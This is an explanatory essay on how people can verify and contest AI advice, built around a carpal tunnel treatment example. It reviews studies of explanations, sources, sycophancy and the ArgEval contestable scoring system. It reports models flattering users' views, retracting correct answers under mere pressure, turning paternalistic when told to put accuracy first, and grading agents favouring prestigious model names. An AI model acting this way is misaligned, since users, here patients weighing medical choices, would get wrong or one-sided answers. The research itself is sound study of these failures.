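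Fok and Weld's argument about verification suggests that she can check a medical claim about injections whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. But even if every claim is true, the selection of claims could be one-sided. If her remark tipped the recommendation, the assistant is repeating her sister's opinion as medical advice, and she may count it as a second opinion.

### What explanations and sources did to 308 people

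Kim and colleagues tested how people use such explanations. They recruited 308 US adults online and gave each person eight yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta. The questions were hard, and fewer than half the people in a pilot study got them right. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

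| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is an average of people's accuracy on Theta's right and wrong answers.)

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions whose true answers sound implausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

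Sources alone produced the best overall result, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If people kept to the rates in the table, explanations with sources would do better than sources alone for any assistant that was right more than about 57% of the time. Most developers of current assistants would expect them to exceed that on factual questions.

People opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Part of that difference may be because careful people open more links. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but the links in a chat reply may not be.

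Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. This error was unusually easy to catch because it took only simple division. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

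Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When answers came without sources, adding an explanation reduced the share who said they would probably ask one from 71.4% to 28.2% when Theta was right, and from 65.3% to 27.6% when it was wrong. The drop was nearly as large for wrong answers, which a follow-up question might have corrected. The court study similarly found that explanations reduced people's intention to appeal.

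### Several options, and several answers from one model

The woman could ask for the case for and against all three treatments, much as an evaluative system would present it. She could take that list to her doctor, who knows things the assistant doesn't. But she has already shown the assistant which treatment she favours. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every language model it examined gave people more considerations supporting their view than opposing it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

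The harm from this may be limited, since even chatbots that the researchers deliberately made more sycophantic did not polarize people's choices. She can also reduce the problem without losing anything by not mentioning her sister when she asks.

People can also get alternatives by asking the same question several times, because a model chooses its words partly by chance and its replies vary. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that contradictions between responses can help people notice that an answer is unreliable. The image-labelling experiments more directly compared giving people one answer with giving them several, but a person can scan ten labels much faster than ten paragraphs of medical advice.

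Suppose she asks in five new chats which of two treatments suits her better, and four of the replies favour the injection. Five replies from one model may be no more reliable than one. If the model is right on 70 of 100 questions and repeats the same mistake every time on the other 30, the majority of its replies will also be right on 70. If five doctors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time.

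The replies all come from a model with the same training, and if she pastes in the same message, they all respond to the same remark about her sister. In the giraffe experiment, Betley and colleagues collected many answers to each prompt, and for the most biased models about nine in ten fell on the same side of the threshold. Anyone who counted those answers as votes would have been very confident in a biased result. Comparing replies still gives a useful warning when they disagree, but their agreement may show only that the model is consistent.

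A model from another developer might give a more independent answer, although models often learn from much of the same text. A user who asks one assistant to judge another's advice should remove the other assistant's name. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade responses that one model had written but that were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores when the label named a more capable model. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's.

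### When the assistant gives way

Now the woman replies, "I think it's surgery." She doesn't need a manager's approval or a written justification, so disagreeing is very easy. The danger is that the assistant will change its answer whether or not she has given it a reason to.

This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they already believe or want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model changes a right answer to a wrong one under pressure, from progressive sycophancy, in which it changes a wrong answer to a right one. Progressive sycophancy helps the user, but if a model gives way to every objection, she can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or made one.

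*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which that question alone made models change their answers 46% of the time, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. If a model that is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions changed 46% of its right and wrong answers alike, it would keep about 43 right answers and gain about 9 from its errors. Its total would fall to about 52, barely better than chance. Such a model is easy to contest, but its users would get more correct answers if they didn't object.

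The same paper describes research on what causes such changes. One study traced them to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Another altered a model's internal activity and found that a late stage of processing overrode a correct answer the model had already represented. If that is typical, some of these errors are not caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

The 46% comes from older models, and simple tests of this kind may no longer be informative. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent models scored near the bottom of the sycophancy scale on older probes, including one that checks whether a model retracts its answer after an objection. The paper concludes that the test has become too easy to distinguish between these models. The measured rate can also change substantially when a user's view is presented as a question rather than a statement.

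Tests of longer conversations still find a lot of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) evaluated eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models were often sycophantic when given an ordinary prompt, and about a third of those failures were severe. The opposite failure, treating people coldly, was rare, at 5.5% or less for seven of the models.

An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but it also made replies colder or more paternalistic. This failure increased significantly in seven models, and 51% of the new failures were severe. A single instruction can therefore largely control whether a model gives way, but it may also make the model lecture users.

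### Letting someone decide without pretending to agree

The assistant could reply to the woman, "You're right, surgery is the best option," or "That's your decision. I'd still ask about a splint first, because your symptoms are mild, but here are some questions for a surgeon." Both replies leave the choice to her, but in the first, the assistant responds to her objection by withdrawing information that might change her mind.

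Developers' published rules make much the same distinction. The *Model Spec* instructs OpenAI's models to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to voice concerns about a request, but says it should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The *FIGS* results show that such rules don't guarantee that models will behave this way.

An assistant can acknowledge that a numb hand is frightening without agreeing that surgery is the right treatment. Researchers who study social sycophancy, the excessive protection of someone's self-image, therefore score separately whether a reply validates the person's emotions, whether it avoids direct guidance, and whether it accepts a premise it should have challenged. Accepting a false premise is probably the most dangerous of these in medical advice.

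Sometimes the assistant should change its answer. If the woman adds that she has had symptoms for two years and that the muscle at the base of her thumb is shrinking, the case for surgery becomes much stronger. The assistant should respond to new facts like these but not to mere insistence, so it needs some way of telling the two apart.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating an appeal against an institution as an exchange of arguments with different strengths. A bare claim, such as "your loan should be rejected", is the weakest kind. The applicant can answer with an equally bare denial, which works like the question "why?" and obliges the institution to give a reason. Arguments based on recorded facts, such as the age on an identity card, are the strongest, though the applicant can still dispute them if the record is wrong. The exchange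 ends when one side has no strong enough argument left.

Under this scheme, asking "Are you sure?" would get the woman reasons but not a new answer, while mentioning the shrinking muscle could get her one. Dignum and colleagues also separate explanations from justifications. "We considered your age" explains a refusal, but to justify it, the institution must show that its rules and the law allow that use of age. Their paper presents a concept and doesn't test it.

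### ArgEval and the arguments behind a score

Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) built and tested a similar system, ArgEval, in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. It uses a language model to list the options available in guidelines. For each option, the model writes arguments for and against, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1, and specifies which patients the argument applies to. Given a patient's description, the model picks out the relevant facts, and ArgEval discards the arguments that do not apply.

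An ordinary formula then produces the recommendation. In the simplest version, every option starts at 0.5. The program combines the weights of the supporting arguments, s₁, s₂ and so on, into a single strength:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

It combines the opposing arguments into A in the same way, and the option's final score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A)

ArgEval has not been applied to carpal tunnel syndrome, but an example with invented weights shows how it would work. Two arguments support surgery, "symptoms for over a year" (0.6) and "shrinking thumb muscle" (0.5), and one opposes it, "has not tried a splint" (0.5). The combined support is S = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the opposition is A = 0.5, so surgery scores 0.65.

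| Change | S | A | Score for surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| The patient says her muscle is not shrinking | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| A doctor also lowers "symptoms for over a year" to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| The patient repeats that she disagrees | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The last row shows the difference from a sycophantic assistant. Insisting has no effect because insistence doesn't count as an argument. A user could still adjust the weights until surgery ranked first, but anyone who looked could see the changes.

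These explanations are faithful in the sense that the score comes only from the displayed arguments. But that covers only the last step. A language model generated the arguments and their weights, and nobody can see why it assigned a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.4.

The patient's correction affects only her own case, while the doctor's new weight applies to every later patient whose symptoms have lasted over a year. Dejl and colleagues call the ability to make changes like the doctor's global contestability, which an appeal could not have given the loan applicant.

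The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system used four clinical guidelines to derive arguments about nine treatments. The researchers generated 360 brief patient descriptions by combining ages, tumour locations and a few other facts. An algorithm based on an oncologist's rules labelled each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", for a total of 3,240 labels.

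For the demonstration they chose a version with middling results, which matched 80.09% of the labels. For one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, it ranked surgery and a high-dose course of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. The researchers made two corrections:

- They raised the weights of the arguments against the high-dose radiotherapy and lowered those of the arguments for it.
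- They clarified the descriptions of two patient facts, so that the model would recognise that a tumour in the thalamus counts against surgery.

With both corrections to a single case, the system matched 87.84% of the labels across all patients, 251 more than it did without them.

This is an impressive result, but the test favoured it. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so the correction about surgery was relevant to 120 of them. Real patients differ in many more ways, and one correction would probably apply to fewer of them. The scoring was also lenient. For instance, a score between 0.25 and 0.5 counted as a match for both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended", and the first correction brought the radiotherapy score only just below 0.5. The same language model without ArgEval matched 87.75% of the labels, three fewer labels than the corrected system. ArgEval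 was hardly more accurate, so the case for it depends on people being able to correct it.

No doctors or patients used the system in the test. The researchers understood the formula and knew from labels which recommendations were wrong. A doctor in a clinic would have to notice the mistake, find the argument responsible and choose a better weight. She might also change a recommendation that was right, and her error would then carry over to later patients just as the researchers' corrections did. Dejl and colleagues leave studies with users to future work. In such a study, researchers could plant errors in some of the arguments, count how many edits improved the system and how many damaged it, and then test the edited version on patients the doctors had not seen.

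A hospital would also have to decide who may edit what. The woman with the numb hand knows best how long it has been numb, so she should be able to correct that fact immediately. Changing the weight of an argument would affect other people's treatment, so a clinician would need to review the change first.
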